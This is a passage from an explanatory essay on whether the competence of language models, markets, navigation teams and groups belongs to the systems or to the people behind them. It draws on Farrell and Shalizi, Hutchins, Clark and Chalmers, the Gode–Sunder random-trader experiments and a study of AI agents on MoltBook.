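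Each answer draws on the work of the people who wrote the text the model learned from, the tens of thousands who rated its replies during training, and the users who work out how to phrase their requests. Someone who asks a chatbot for help with a cover letter is therefore dealing indirectly with thousands of earlier job applicants and millions of other letter writers.

Farrell and colleagues credit the intelligence to people because people, like other animals, perceive a changing world and act on it, build new models of it, revise these as evidence comes in, and come up with new goals. They argue that large models don't work this way but generate text and images without any conception of truth and falsity, which is why the models keep making things up. Shalizi, the statistician among the four, goes further in his own essay and denies that language models have goals even in the way a thermostat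 does. In his account, a model told to be an agent produces the sort of text that would follow a description of an agent. He thinks the fear that such models will become uncontrollable is about as sensible as a nightmare about library card catalogues going feral.

People are nevertheless quick to see agents in these systems. Farrell and colleagues suggest that this is because humans have always passed on information through stories about invented characters, and they call chatbots the successors of Hercules and Peter Rabbit. *Shoggoths amongst us* (Farrell, 2023) compares markets, bureaucracies and language models to a Ouija board, where several people rest their fingers on a pointer that seems to spell out a message from someone else. The comparison shows how a system can look purposeful without having a purpose. But it doesn't explain why markets and language models are often good at solving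 problems when Ouija boards are not.

A better explanation is that these systems store solutions people have already found. Shalizi borrows a distinction from the historian Jacques Barzun, who wrote in 1959 that intelligence belongs to individuals and dies with them, whereas "intellect" is intelligence that a community has stored in signs, methods and habits. Inventing the alphabet took a great deal of intelligence, but millions of people who could never have invented it have learned to use it. A chart contains intellect in Barzun's sense. Shalizi thinks language models likewise give people access to stored intellect but offer no creative intelligence.

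### Coarse-graining

Farrell and Shalizi take the comparison with markets and bureaucracies further in an essay that the Knight First Amendment Institute published in May 2026. They begin with Simon's idea that people live in a very complicated world and can process only a little information. People therefore settle for good-enough solutions and build institutions that divide the work of gathering knowledge and making decisions. These institutions depend on coarse-grainings, or simplified summaries.

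Macaques signal submission to each other, and these signals give the troop a rough consensus about which animals would win a fight. A macaque can then decide whether to fight or give way without remembering every past encounter.

People can lose money because of the details a coarse-graining leaves out. In nineteenth-century Chicago, grain merchants sorted grain into grades so that buyers could trade it without inspection. Suppose, to use invented figures, that wheat must be at least 95% clean to count as top grade. One farmer delivers a load that is 99% clean and receives the top price, while another delivers an equal load that is 91% clean and receives less. The owner of the grain elevator, the storehouse where farmers sold their crop, mixes the two loads into one that is 95% clean and sells it all at the top price. Chicago's elevator owners did profit from mixing grades, and farmers who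 felt cheated had trouble organising against a system that looked purely technical.

Farrell and Shalizi describe a language model as a social relation between its users and the people who wrote its training text. Because the machine stands between them, users have the illusion that they are dealing with the machine alone. Researchers with access to the model and its training text can trace connections from an output back to particular documents and their authors. This is a weaker version of what Block's programmers could say about the pun, since a model's answer usually depends on many authors who each contributed a little.

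The essay also claims that markets and bureaucracies, like current AI, lack anything that can reasonably be described as intentionality. A wheat price clearly has what Searle calls derived intentionality, because people use it to represent something about wheat. Farrell and Shalizi seem to mean purposes, though, since they go on to criticise the habit of treating nations and markets as agents with goals. The claim is plausible for markets but less obvious for bureaucracies, which the essay itself describes as repeatedly reformulating their goals at every level. Farrell and Shalizi would presumably say that the officials do the reformulating. But officials may together decide something that none of them would have chosen alone, and the essay assumes, without much argument, that this does not amount to a purpose of the organisation.

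Coarse-graining alone cannot show that a system lacks intelligence, because people also think in summaries. As Farrell and Shalizi point out, no organism can grasp its surroundings in full detail. Their case therefore has to depend on abilities that people have and the systems lack.

### Knowledge from other people

People acquire most of their knowledge from others. A doctor who recognises measles relies on descriptions that earlier doctors wrote, and hardly anyone has personally checked that the Earth goes round the Sun. If knowledge from outside could never count towards a system's own intelligence, the intelligence in the doctor's diagnosis would belong to those earlier doctors rather than to her.

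Block considers the objection that, by his reasoning, any intelligent machine's intelligence would really be its programmers'. He replies that a machine with general ways of learning and solving problems would have its own intelligence, just as people do, even though their parents did much to produce it. In a footnote he adds that his list machine would be just as unintelligent if it had come about by cosmic accident, without programmers. It is unintelligent because it only looks things up. A person with a perfect memory and no knowledge of Chinese would be in the same position if they memorized a set of replies and used them to hold a conversation, whose brilliance would belong entirely to whoever wrote the replies.

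Farrell and colleagues also base their case on more than where knowledge comes from. They stress that humans have always depended on what they learn from one another, but they also think people add something, because "without innovation, there would be no point to imitation". A child who hears that the stove is hot can touch it and find out. The contrast between people and machines therefore depends on what each can do with the knowledge it receives, and it can shrink as machines change. A language model that only continues text cannot check it against the world, but one that can run the code it writes, read the error message and try again has at least a limited way of detecting its errors.

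### New cases

A language model can also respond to requests that nobody has made before. Farrell gives the example of asking for a summary of one of Richard Stark's crime novels in the style of Shakespeare. The model does not need a stored copy of such a summary. There are perhaps $10^{301}$ plausible texts of 1,000 characters, so a model with a trillion ($10^{12}$) adjustable numbers has no room for a list like Block's and has to compute its replies.

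Shalizi explains this ability as smoothing, a standard technique in statistics. Suppose a 100-square-metre house sold for 200,000 dollars and a similar 120-square-metre house sold for 240,000. A simple smoother would value a 110-square-metre house at the average, 220,000 dollars, even if no house of that size had ever been sold. Language models do something far more elaborate with text. They treat different-looking passages as similar when similar words are likely to come next, so they can give sensible answers to prompts that were not in their training data.

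Averaging two house prices can handle a new case without being intelligent, so the ability to handle one proves little by itself. But it undermines Block's reason for crediting the programmers, because nobody thought of the Shakespearean summary in advance. Similarly, the engineers who built Deep Blue deserve credit for its method, but the machine found the moves that beat Kasparov. The engineers could not have beaten him themselves, so its victory was more than a replay of their own skill at chess.

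Averaging house prices is far from thinking, but Block could not say where between the two intelligence begins. He argued that his machine's information processing lacked the necessary "richness", perhaps because it did not apply abstract principles, and admitted he wished he could say more. His argument didn't require him to, since one can reject a definition of life that includes paper clips without having a better one. But anyone who wants to decide whether a language model is intelligent does need to know what richness is.

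Farrell and Shalizi offer some evidence that current AI lacks an important part of intelligence. A statistical model that performs well on average tends to do worse in unusual situations. They quote an argument by the computer scientists Ali Alkhatib and Michael Bernstein that an official who meets an unforeseen case uses it to understand the policy better, whereas an algorithm applies the boundary it learned in training, sometimes with misplaced confidence. They also cite the political scientist Daniel Berliner, who wrote in 2024 that language models were good at sorting public comments on government proposals into broad groups but weak at spotting the rare comment that raises a new problem. Alkhatib and Bernstein were writing in 2019, three years before the release of ChatGPT, and Berliner's article is also older than the models now in use. Unlike the Chinese room argument, both points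 can be tested on new systems.

### What the critics allow for future machines

None of these writers claims that a machine could never be intelligent. Searle holds that brains are machines, and that an artificial machine with the same causal powers could think. He denies only that running a program would be enough. He considers it an empirical question whether other materials could produce thought, like whether photosynthesis could work with a chemistry different from chlorophyll's.

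Farrell and colleagues see no reason in principle why an artificial system couldn't one day perceive the world, form its own models of it and revise them. They note that some robotics work already attempts this, but in March 2025 they judged all such systems to be "very far" from human abilities, and they denied that making language models larger would turn them into intelligent agents. In 2026 Farrell and Shalizi gave more weight to the argument that even something close to human-level general AI would still produce lossy summaries. That is probably true, but it is equally true of people, so it does little to settle whether such a system would be intelligent.

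James Evans, the sociologist who co-wrote the 2025 *Science* article, has since described AI somewhat differently. *Artificial Intelligence and the New Science of Culture* (Guilbeault, Srinivasa Desikan and Evans, 2026) still calls AI systems a cultural and social technology, but it also describes a model as both an instrument for reading a culture and "a new actor rewriting it". An actor in this sense doesn't need goals, since the printing press rewrote European culture without any. Still, the *Science* article's picture of a system that only samples text and images fits a language model on its own better than it fits the tool-using AI agents of 2026.

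## The case that people and their tools form one thinking system

Edwin Hutchins, an anthropologist who worked for the US Navy and navigated racing yachts, watched sailors at work and came to reject the idea that the intelligence in a chart must belong either to the chart or to its makers. *Cognition in the Wild* (Hutchins, 1995) treats a ship's navigation team as a single "cognitive and computational system". This approach, called distributed cognition, treats thinking as a process that runs through several people and their equipment, so researchers can examine what a whole team can work out as well as what each sailor can.

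### Fixing a ship's position

At sea, one sailor usually does the navigation alone. Near a port, however, the calculations may be too much for any individual, as Seifert and Hutchins explain in *Learning from Error*, so a team takes over. Keller and Bazerman's *Review Symposium* (1996) describes how this worked on the helicopter carrier that Hutchins calls the USS *Palau*, as it passed through San Diego harbour. Up to ten people took part, and they usually repeated the following steps every three minutes:

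1. Sailors on the two sides of the ship sight three landmarks and read off the bearing of each, which is its direction in degrees clockwise from north.
2. They report the bearings over an intercom to a recorder on the bridge.
3. The recorder writes the bearings in a log and repeats them aloud.
4. A plotter uses a tool like a protractor to draw each bearing as a line on the chart. The ship is inside the small triangle where the three lines meet.

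Another sailor measures the water's depth at the same time, and the team periodically compares its visual sightings with radar and other readings.

A simple example with invented positions shows how much of the calculation the chart has already done. Suppose that, measured from one corner of the chart, a church tower is 2 miles east and 8 miles north, and a lighthouse is 5 miles east and 6 miles north. From the ship, the tower is due north and the lighthouse is exactly northeast. If the ship is x miles east and y miles north of the corner, then

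$$x = 2 \qquad \text{and} \qquad 5 - x = 6 - y$$

The first equation holds because the tower is due north, and the second because something exactly northeast is as far east as it is north. The ship is therefore 2 miles east and 3 miles north of the corner. The plotter gets the same answer without algebra by drawing two lines, because surveyors have already put the landmarks on paper at the right angles and distances. Hutchins calls this precomputation, a term he applies to the tools as well as the stored results.

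Hutchins calls the chart "an analog computer" in a passage quoted on a mariners' forum, *One Knot (could have been) Equal about 1.5 Degrees*. A contributor there objects that this is a narrow specialist's view.

### Why the team differs from its members

Two bearings are enough to fix a position, but the team takes a third to expose mistakes. Suppose a water tank is 6 miles east and 3 miles north of the corner, which puts it due east of the ship, at 090 degrees. If a sailor reports 080 by mistake, the third line crosses the first about 0.7 miles south of the ship's true position. The plotter sees a large triangle and knows that something is wrong.

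Seifert and Hutchins found surprisingly high rates of error on the ships they observed, yet the teams caught and corrected virtually all the errors themselves. One reason is that sailors learn to take bearings before they move on to plotting, so a plotter who receives a strange bearing has usually done the job that produced it and can guess what went wrong.

A sailor can take a bearing correctly by reading three digits from a scale, without thinking about the direction they stand for. The plotter turns the digits back into a direction. This division of labour makes each job easier, but sailors who think only about digits often miss errors they would notice if they pictured the direction. Seifert and Hutchins suggest giving them a display of the full 360 degrees as a reminder.

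Nobody on the *Palau* was aware of everything going on during a fix. Hutchins concludes that some achievements of this kind belong to the group and not to any individual. He also warns that groups do not always think better than individuals, and in his computer simulations of groups of simple neural networks, more communication did not always help. A team's abilities depend on how its members divide the work and pass on results, so a list of what each member knows would not be enough to predict them.

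Bazerman's reading of Hutchins, that much of the work happens outside people's heads and leaves each person with a smaller mental task, fits the evidence from the ship better than Bruno Latour's. Latour, a sociologist who also contributed to the *Review Symposium*, takes Hutchins to have shown that cognition has nothing to do with individual minds. The evidence does not support so strong a claim, because someone still has to recognise the church tower and the plotter has to know what a bearing is.

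### Otto's notebook

Hutchins studied teams, but the philosophers Andy Clark and David Chalmers made a similar argument about one person in *The Extended Mind* (1998). They start with the video game Tetris, in which players fit falling shapes into gaps. Turning a shape mentally takes about 1,000 milliseconds, while turning it on the screen with a button takes about 300, including the time to choose the button. Experiments by David Kirsh and Paul Maglio indicated that players often press the button to find out whether a shape will fit, not only to move it into place.

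If a player had a brain implant that turned the shape just as the button does, most people would call the implant's work part of the player's thinking. Clark and Chalmers ask why the button should be any different, when the only obvious difference is that it is outside the skull. Their general rule, now known as the parity principle, is that if people would count a process as thinking when it happened in the head, they should count it as thinking when it happens elsewhere. Wheeler notes that early defences of the extended mind concentrated on this principle. Clark's later wording adds that the outside object is part of the process only while it plays that role.

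Clark and Chalmers then extend the argument from processes to beliefs. Inga hears about an exhibition at the Museum of Modern Art in New York, remembers that the museum is on 53rd Street, and goes there. Otto has Alzheimer's disease and writes everything he learns in a notebook he always carries. He hears about the same exhibition, looks up the address in his notebook, and goes to 53rd Street too. Inga believed that the museum was on 53rd Street even before she thought about it. Clark and Chalmers say that Otto did too, because his notebook does for him what memory does for her. If he had written "51st Street" by mistake, he would have gone there instead, even if his brain had been exactly the same.

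A natural reply is that Otto believed only that the address was in his notebook, and learned the address when he looked. Clark answers in *Memento's Revenge* that one could equally say Inga believed only that the address was in her memory, and learned it when she remembered. Nobody describes Inga this way, because the extra step explains nothing. Otto consults his notebook so habitually that the step is just as unnecessary for him.

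This answer depends on Otto using the notebook fluently. If he often had to stop and wonder whether he had written something down, his beliefs about the notebook would help to explain what he did. Clark and Chalmers allow that conscious experience may depend only on the brain, and they don't claim that the notebook feels anything. They point out that most of a person's beliefs are unconscious at any given moment.

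### Which tools pass

Clark and Chalmers identify four features that make Otto's case convincing:

- He rarely acts without consulting the notebook when it would be relevant.
- He can get at the information without difficulty.
- He automatically accepts what he finds there.
- He consciously accepted the information in the past, which is why it is in the notebook.

They are less sure about the fourth, since people may pick up some beliefs without ever consciously accepting them. Clark's later list has only the first three. The table applies all four to a chart, a search engine and the control system of a power grid.

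| Tool and user | Regularly consulted | Easy to get at | Automatically trusted | Accepted earlier | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Otto's notebook | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Passes |
| Chart, for a plotter in familiar waters | Yes | Yes | Mostly | Partly | Comes close |
| Search engine, for an ordinary user | Often | Yes | Usually not | Rarely | Fails |
| Grid control system, for an operator on duty | Yes | Yes | In part | Rarely | Borderline |
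| Grid control system, for a household | No | No | Not consulted | No | Fails |

The chart qualifies more easily as part of a thinking process than as a store of beliefs. When used to fix the ship's position, it does work that a gifted navigator could in principle do mentally, so it meets the parity principle. But a plotter entering a harbour for the first time doesn't already believe everything on the chart, any more than a tourist believes everything in an unread guidebook. A chart of the same harbour locked in a drawer wouldn't qualify as either.

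In 1998 Clark and Chalmers thought the internet would probably fail several of their conditions for being part of a person's mind, unless that person was unusually reliant on it, skilled with it and trusting of it. Phones have since made the internet much easier to access, but in *Memento's Revenge* Clark still excludes Google on a mobile device because users don't automatically accept what they find. It might qualify for someone who always believes the first result, because the conditions concern how information guides a person, and false beliefs guide people too.

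A grid's control system has to keep electricity generation and consumption constantly in balance. When consumption exceeds generation, the generators slow slightly and the grid's frequency drops. Automatic controls then raise output, while operators watch screens that summarise measurements from a large area. An operator may trust some of this equipment much as Otto trusts his notebook. On 14 August 2003, alarm software in an Ohio control room failed without warning. Because the operators heard no alarms, they did not realise that power lines were failing, and the blackout that followed affected about 50 million people. The comparison with Otto is limited, however, because operators also question readings that look wrong, and the automatic controls act regardless of what anyone believes.

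### The pencil that thinks

The best-known objection comes from the philosophers Fred Adams and Ken Aizawa. They open *Defending the Bounds of Cognition* with a joke about a pencil that thinks 2 + 2 = 4 because it is coupled to a mathematician. The joke illustrates what they call the coupling-constitution fallacy, the mistake of concluding that a thing is part of a thinker's mind because it interacts closely with the thinker. The nerves that lead to a muscle make it contract, yet they are not part of the muscle. In *The coupling-constitution fallacy revisited* (2012), Aizawa argues that even the simplest versions of this mistake are more common in the literature than supporters of extended cognition recognise.

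If close interaction is not enough to distinguish thinking from other processes, other criteria are needed, and Adams and Aizawa propose two. First, thinking must involve states that, unlike the words in Otto's notebook, do not get their meaning from convention. Second, it must work in the ways psychologists have found that brains work. People, for example, remember the first and last items on a list better than those in the middle, but a notebook has no such pattern. Adams and Aizawa accept that a mind could in principle extend beyond the head, but think the evidence shows that human minds do not.

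Clark replies to the first requirement by imagining Martians who store pictures of printed words in their brains and read them when needed. The words would have only conventional meaning, but people would surely count them as part of the Martians' memory. Clark thinks it is enough for the notebook to be connected to a brain whose states have meaning of their own. This is a good reply to anyone who demands such meaning in every part of a mind, but Adams and Aizawa deny making that demand. They require it somewhere in each process, and a process that includes Otto reading his notebook has it in his brain. Their first requirement therefore excludes the notebook by itself but not the combination of Otto and his notebook.

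The second requirement is harder for Clark to meet. He answers that processes inside the brain may differ from one another as much as they differ from processes outside it. For example, conscious vision and the unconscious vision that guides a reaching hand may work quite differently, yet psychologists study both. Adams and Aizawa respond that a brain contains a limited number of mechanisms, whereas people can make tools from anything and on any principle, so a single science of brains and tools is unlikely.

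Some of their evidence is out of date. They argued that electronic devices process information differently from brains because brains can handle language and recognise faces in many conditions, which the devices of the time could not do. Phones now do both. They may still work on different principles from brains, but we can no longer infer that from an inability to do these tasks.

### Parts and wholes

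Clark's most effective reply to the joke about the pencil is that nobody claimed a pencil thinks by itself. A single cell in a monkey's visual cortex doesn't think about the pattern the monkey is looking at, but it is part of the system that does. Clark thinks it makes no more sense to ask whether a pencil is "cognitive" by itself than to ask the same about the cell. The conditions for Otto's notebook are meant to settle when an object becomes part of a thinking system rather than something the system merely uses.

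Shapiro (2009), in *Review of F. Adams, K. Aizawa, The bounds of cognition*, highlights Adams and Aizawa's distinction between an extended cognitive system and extended cognition. A refrigerator's thermostat belongs to a cooling system, although the cooling happens elsewhere. Otto and his notebook could likewise form one system even if all the thinking happened in Otto's brain. On that reading the disagreement is much smaller than it first appears, because both sides can accept that the notebook does not think and that Otto copes far better with it than without it. They still disagree about whether looking something up is part of thinking or only supplies material for it. This is hard to settle because, as Adams and Aizawa admit, psychology has no established theory of what makes a process cognitive.

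Either answer allows a tool to be part of something intelligent without being intelligent itself. The nautical chart is probably such a tool, since it cannot notice a new sandbank or decide where to go. The navigation team includes people who can do these things, and it does far better with the chart than without it.

### Minds without limits

One objection to counting a notebook as part of a mind is that almost anything would then count. Adams and Aizawa say that by Clark's reasoning even a rock would belong to someone's memory if the person always carried it, used it often and trusted it. Clark could agree if the rock had addresses carved into it, but a blank rock would hold no information to consult, so the conditions would not apply.

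A more serious worry is that the argument may extend the mind too far. A phone may hold a person's appointments, but the phone depends on a charger, the charger on a power station and the power station on miners or gas workers. If everything necessary for remembering an appointment were part of the mind, all of these would be too. But the brain depends on blood from the heart, and nobody says that the heart stores memories. Clark and Chalmers can therefore count the phone's calendar as part of the mind, because it holds the information that guides the person, and leave out the power station, which only keeps the phone running.

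This leaves the boundary of the mind vague. Clark and Chalmers accept that intermediate cases may have no definite answer, and that people can reasonably apply different standards in different contexts. Many useful categories, such as mountains, have vague boundaries. Drawing the boundary narrowly is also difficult. Herbert Simon suggested treating even the brain's memory as an outside resource that the real thinking processes search. Clark and Chalmers remark that this would make the mind smaller than most people would like.

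### Infrastructure with millions of users

A power grid raises a different difficulty because there is no single thinker whose mind it could extend. The conditions for an extended mind all refer to a particular person who consults, trusts and accepts the information, but millions of people use the grid without consulting it. When a family switches on a kettle, demand rises slightly and the control system responds, but no information in that system guides the family the way the notebook guides Otto.

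A shared resource could still be part of each person's thinking system, as long as it plays the right role for that person. Clark and Chalmers think that one partner in a very close couple may serve as the other's memory. A couple could also share a notebook that both trust. A public database might play the right role for a few devoted specialists but not for anyone else.

Hutchins's approach handles infrastructure better because it doesn't require the thinking to belong to one person. His unit is a team with a task. A grid's control room fits this description because its staff and equipment work together to keep the supply stable, much as the *Palau*'s team worked to fix a position. The control room can therefore be a thinking system even though the grid's cables and customers are not parts of anyone's mind. The comparison is weaker if the system includes everybody who uses electricity,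 since they each want something from the supply but share no task. Having a common task also doesn't establish that a team has goals of its own, as an agent would.

### AI assistants

Otto's notebook contains what he wrote in it, whereas an AI assistant composes answers its user has never seen. An assistant is easy to reach and some people consult it constantly, so whether it counts as part of the user's thinking depends mainly on trust. A user who checks each answer is treating the assistant like another person whose opinions must be weighed. Accepting every answer is closer to how Otto uses his notebook, but it also means adopting the assistant's mistakes.

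Clark applies his view to generative AI in *Extending Minds with Generative AI* (*Nature Communications*, 2025). He argues that it is human nature to build hybrid thinking systems out of brains and tools, and he is less worried than many people that AI will make its users stop thinking. In one of his examples, people began to play more original moves in Go after computer programs surpassed the best human players, and they were not simply copying the programs. Clark also wants people to get better at judging when to trust an AI system.

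That advice seems to conflict with the requirement of automatic trust, since someone who follows it will question an assistant's answers. Judging trust by subject could reconcile the two. People trust their memory for their own address but doubt it for a phone number they heard once. Clark and Chalmers allow for this when they suggest that a waiter might hold a regular customer's beliefs about the customer's favourite meals, though presumably about little else. A programmer could likewise rely on an assistant for the commands of a familiar programming language but check everything it writes about tax law.

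The company that runs an assistant can also change it for all its users at once. Clark and Chalmers raised a similar problem when they asked whether Otto would believe new information that someone else had put in his notebook, but they left the question open. Under the fourth condition, that the user once accepted the information, neither such entries nor most of what an assistant writes would count as the user's beliefs. Without that condition, a software update could change what millions of people believe before they read the new information.

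AI agents that work alone for hours fit the argument less well than assistants that answer questions. In Tetris, the player and the screen respond to each other several times a second, and a ship's plotter works on the chart throughout each position fix. But a user who gives an agent a task in the evening and reads the result the next morning chooses the goal and can judge the outcome, but does none of the work in between. During the night, the user is no more part of the process than a client is while an architect draws the plans.

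## Experiments on whether competence comes from the system or its members

Researchers can test whether a group owes its success to its members or to its organisation by keeping the organisation and replacing the members. In an experiment published in 1993, the economists Dhananjay Gode and Shyam Sunder replaced the business students trading in a market with programs that named prices at random. The market captured almost exactly the same share of the possible gains.

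### Random traders

The experiment grew out of a course on computer trading programs that Sunder began teaching at Carnegie Mellon University after the stock market crash of 1987, which many investigators blamed on such programs. *The importance of structural rationality* (Sunder, 2023) describes how his students first traded with one another by keyboard and then wrote programs to trade for them.

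Six buyers and six sellers traded an unnamed good. The experimenters gave every seller a private cost for each unit and every buyer a private value. One seller, for example, could sell up to six units, at a cost of 34 dollars for the first and 46 dollars for the second. Sellers earned the difference between the price and their cost, and buyers earned the difference between their value and the price. They traded in a continuous double auction, whose rules Ladley (2012), in *Zero intelligence in economics and finance*, sets out:

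- At any time, any buyer can bid for one unit and any seller can offer one.
- A new bid must be higher than the best existing bid, and a new offer must be lower than the best existing offer.
- As soon as a bid and an offer meet or cross, the two traders exchange a unit at the price that came first.
- The trade cancels all other bids and offers, and everyone starts again.

Economic theory predicts that the price will settle where buyers want exactly as many units as sellers will supply, which in this market was between 82 and 86 dollars. The students knew only their own values or costs, but their prices soon settled in the low eighties. Their programs also reached the predicted range, though with more fluctuation.

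The students then asked Sunder for a program to compete against, so he and Gode wrote one with a one-line strategy. It picked prices at random, between its cost and 200 dollars when selling and between zero and its value when buying. It had no memory, learned nothing and did not try to increase its profit, but it never named a price at which it would lose money. Twelve copies of this program, trading with one another, achieved about 99% of the possible gains. Gode and Sunder spent months looking for a mistake in their software and found many bugs, but none changed the result.

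They also tested random programs that could name any price from 1 to 200, even one that would lose money. The table combines Sunder's account with Ladley's summary of the published experiment, which covered five patterns of values and costs.

| Traders | Share of possible gains achieved | Prices |
|---|---|---|
| Business students | About 99% | Settled quickly near the predicted price |
| Random programs that refuse losses | About 99% | Scattered, but closer to the prediction late in each trading period |
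| Random programs that accept losses | About 90% at best | Did not settle |

### How the rules help

The percentages in the table measure efficiency, which is the traders' total gain divided by the largest total they could have made. The price of each trade doesn't affect the total, because it only determines how the buyer and seller divide their gain.

Suppose three buyers value a good at 10, 8 and 4, and three sellers have costs of 3, 5 and 9. The best result is for the buyers at 10 and 8 to buy from the sellers at 3 and 5:

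$$(10 + 8) - (3 + 5) = 10$$

The last buyer and seller should not trade, because the good would cost 9 to supply and be worth only 4. But suppose the buyer at 10 happens to buy from the seller at 9, the buyer at 8 from the seller at 5, and the buyer at 4 from the seller at 3:

$$(10 - 9) + (8 - 5) + (4 - 3) = 5$$

All six traders have made a deal and nobody has lost money, yet efficiency is only 50%. If trading continues until no profitable deal is left, the total gain can only be 10, 6 or 5. Refusing losses therefore guarantees half the possible gain in this example, and any gain beyond that depends on the auction.

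It does so by giving priority to high bids and low offers. The buyer who values the good at 4 never bids more than 4, while the buyer who values it at 10 often does. If both bid at random, the second buyer bids higher 80% of the time.

Gode and Sunder also worked out how well this rule performs in the worst case. Suppose a seller has one unit that costs nothing to supply. One buyer values it at 1, and a very large crowd of others value it at v, which is less than 1. Each buyer bids at random up to their own value, and the highest bid wins. Somebody in the crowd will bid very close to v, so the buyer who values the unit most will lose whenever their own bid is below v. This happens with probability v, and it wastes a gain of 1 − v. The expected loss is therefore

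$$v(1 - v) \leq \tfrac{1}{4}$$

The loss is largest when v is one half, because a crowd with low values rarely wins, and a crowd with high values wins often but little value is lost when it does. Expected efficiency therefore never falls below 75%, although no bidder is trying to achieve this. If the seller instead gave the unit to someone at random, the crowd would almost always get it. Sunder reports that the minimum efficiency rises to 81% when sellers also name prices and everyone can keep trying.

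### Rules or traders?

Sunder concludes that a certain kind of intelligence is "embedded in the rules and structure of markets". In *Market-based Architectures in RL and Beyond*, Pallavi Sudhir and Tran-Thanh (2025) similarly cite the experiment as evidence of "emergent intelligent behaviour". They propose AI systems in which simple programs bid against one another for the right to act.

In *Individual Rationality and Market Efficiency*, the economists Gjerstad and Shachat argue that Gode and Sunder's ban on losses describes how the traders behave and is not a market rule. A market can stop a buyer from bidding more money than she has, but not from bidding more than the good is worth to her, because the organisers don't know that value. To enforce such a rule, they would have to interrogate buyers and confiscate their spare cash. Both kinds of random program traded under the same auction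 rules, so the difference between their results must come from the traders.

Gjerstad and Shachat are right about this, but the trait they identify is very modest. For the auction to achieve nearly all the possible gains, traders only need to know what a unit is worth to them and refuse bad deals.

Gjerstad and Shachat compared typical trading periods and found that prices scattered more widely with random traders (standard deviation 8.53) than with people (1.70). With a program that estimated from past trades how likely each offer was to succeed and chose the most profitable one, the standard deviation was 1.74. Random traders' prices tend to draw closer together during a trading period as the range of remaining values and costs narrows, but they scatter again when the next period begins.

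*Zero is Not Enough* (Cliff and Bruten, 1997) showed that random traders' average price can also differ considerably from the equilibrium price when supply and demand are asymmetric, and that probability theory can predict the difference. Suppose many sellers can each supply a good for 50 dollars. Competition should push the price down to 50, but a random seller never asks less than 50 and nearly always asks more, so the average price has to be higher. A human seller who kept losing customers would lower the price.

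This limits how far the experiment supports Hayek's view that distant people can learn from prices how scarce a good is. Gjerstad and Shachat imagine a grain exchange where successive buyers pay 624, 371 and 736 dollars for the same contract. The grain might still reach the buyers who value it most, but a baker abroad would learn little from those prices. The auction rules are enough to get goods to roughly the right people, but prices are dependable only if traders learn.

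The experimenters also told every trader what each unit was worth. A miller has to work this out before bidding for wheat, by estimating how much flour customers will buy and what other grain will cost. A merchant who stores wheat has to judge next year's harvest. Random traders don't have to do any of this, so their success doesn't show how a market acquires the knowledge behind its bids. Human traders find it hard to judge what something is worth. Ladley describes laboratory markets in an asset whose true value falls steadily. People often pay too much for it at first, and the price later crashes.

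The 99% efficiency result comes from a single market, so it does not show that simple rules could coordinate a whole economy equally well. In Hayek's example, a tin shortage spreads through many markets. Sunder reports that efficiency declines when random traders operate in several linked markets and hold stocks between them.

### A general factor in groups

People who do well on one mental test tend to do well on others, and psychologists call the common element general intelligence. In *Evidence for a Collective Intelligence Factor in the Performance of Human Groups* (2010), Anita Woolley and colleagues tested whether groups show the same pattern. They put 699 people into groups of two to five and gave the groups tasks such as solving visual puzzles, brainstorming, making moral judgements and negotiating over limited resources. Groups that did well on one task tended to do well on others.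 In the first of two studies, a single statistical factor accounted for 43% of the variation in the groups' scores.

That figure needs a baseline. If a researcher gives groups five tasks and every pair of tasks has the same correlation r, the largest factor accounts for a share of

$$\frac{1 + 4r}{5}$$

This share would be 20% even if the tasks were uncorrelated. A share of 43% corresponds to a correlation of about 0.29 between tasks, which is real but modest.

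The average of the members' individual intelligence scores had a correlation of only about 0.15 with the group factor, so it accounted for roughly 2% of the variation. The best member's score was not a much better predictor. Groups scored higher when their members were good at recognising emotions from photographs of people's eyes and when they shared the talking more evenly.

This only partly supports the claim, often drawn from it, that organisation matters more than members. Turn-taking is a feature of the group, but reading emotions is a skill of individual members, just as solving puzzles is. The study also did not randomly assign groups to talk evenly or unevenly. Taking turns evenly may help groups perform well, or members may talk more evenly when the work is going well.

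Marcus Credé and Garett Howardson challenged the factor itself in *The Structure of Group Task Performance* (2017). They reanalysed the original data and data from later studies, and argued that a general factor explained too little of the performance on many tasks. They also pointed out that a few groups who hardly tried could make it look as if there were a general factor. Such groups do badly on every task, which produces correlations between tasks that may have nothing to do with ability.

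Christoph Riedl and colleagues, including Woolley, responded with much more evidence in *Quantifying Collective Intelligence in Human Groups* (2021). They pooled 22 studies with more than 5,000 people in 1,356 groups and again found a general factor. How well a group worked together predicted its score better than its members' individual skills did. The pooled data make it unlikely that the factor was an accident of the original sample. They are weaker evidence about what the factor consists of, since a group that habitually works hard would also tend to do well on many tasks. Whether that counts against the factor depends on whether effort is part of group intelligence.

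### Two million agents

With AI systems, researchers can study much larger groups. Li, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Superminds Test*, experimented on MoltBook, a social network where more than two million AI agents post, comment and vote. They set a higher standard than Woolley's team, counting a group as collectively intelligent only if it does better than its best member working alone.

Li and colleagues posted problems from accounts that looked like those of ordinary agents. The hardest were 2,158 questions from Humanity's Last Exam, a collection of expert-level problems. About 98% of these posts received no comments, and the discussions reached the right answer on 0.14% of the questions. Working alone, the language model GPT-5.2 answered 7.0% correctly and Claude Sonnet 4.6 answered 15.7%.

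Most of that gap comes from questions that received no comments. Among the 35 that received some, the discussion produced the right answer to three, while GPT-5.2 alone solved five and Claude Sonnet 4.6 solved seven. Differences of this size could easily be due to chance. Li and colleagues also removed the explicit answers from the comments and gave the rest to nine models as hints. Three models improved, one stayed the same and five got worse. GPT-5.2 went from three correct answers to five with the hints, but it had already scored five without them in the earlier comparison.

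Easier tasks gave a better idea of what was wrong. In one, the agents had to solve school arithmetic problems whose facts were scattered among several comments. Ordinary agents left 93 of the 103 posts unanswered, but 11 of the 12 attempts on the others were correct. In another, an agent only had to read the last number in a thread and post the next one in the sequence. Thirty-five of the 50 threads received no reply, and only 6 of the 17 replies in the rest were correct.

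The arithmetic results suggest that the agents could combine information from different sources but seldom tried to. This is unsurprising, since nobody had assigned them the problems or offered a reward. People on a social network would also ignore most exam questions from strangers, whereas a company would assign the questions to an employee. The experiment shows that having many agents is not enough, but it does not show which kind of organisation would help, because Li and colleagues did not test the same agents with assigned jobs.

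MoltBook had able agents but no rules that turned their comments into an answer, whereas Gode and Sunder's market had traders with almost no ability and strict rules that turned each bid into progress towards a good result. The tasks are too different to compare directly, but both results count against the idea that a group's performance is simply the sum of its members' abilities.

### Conversations inside one model

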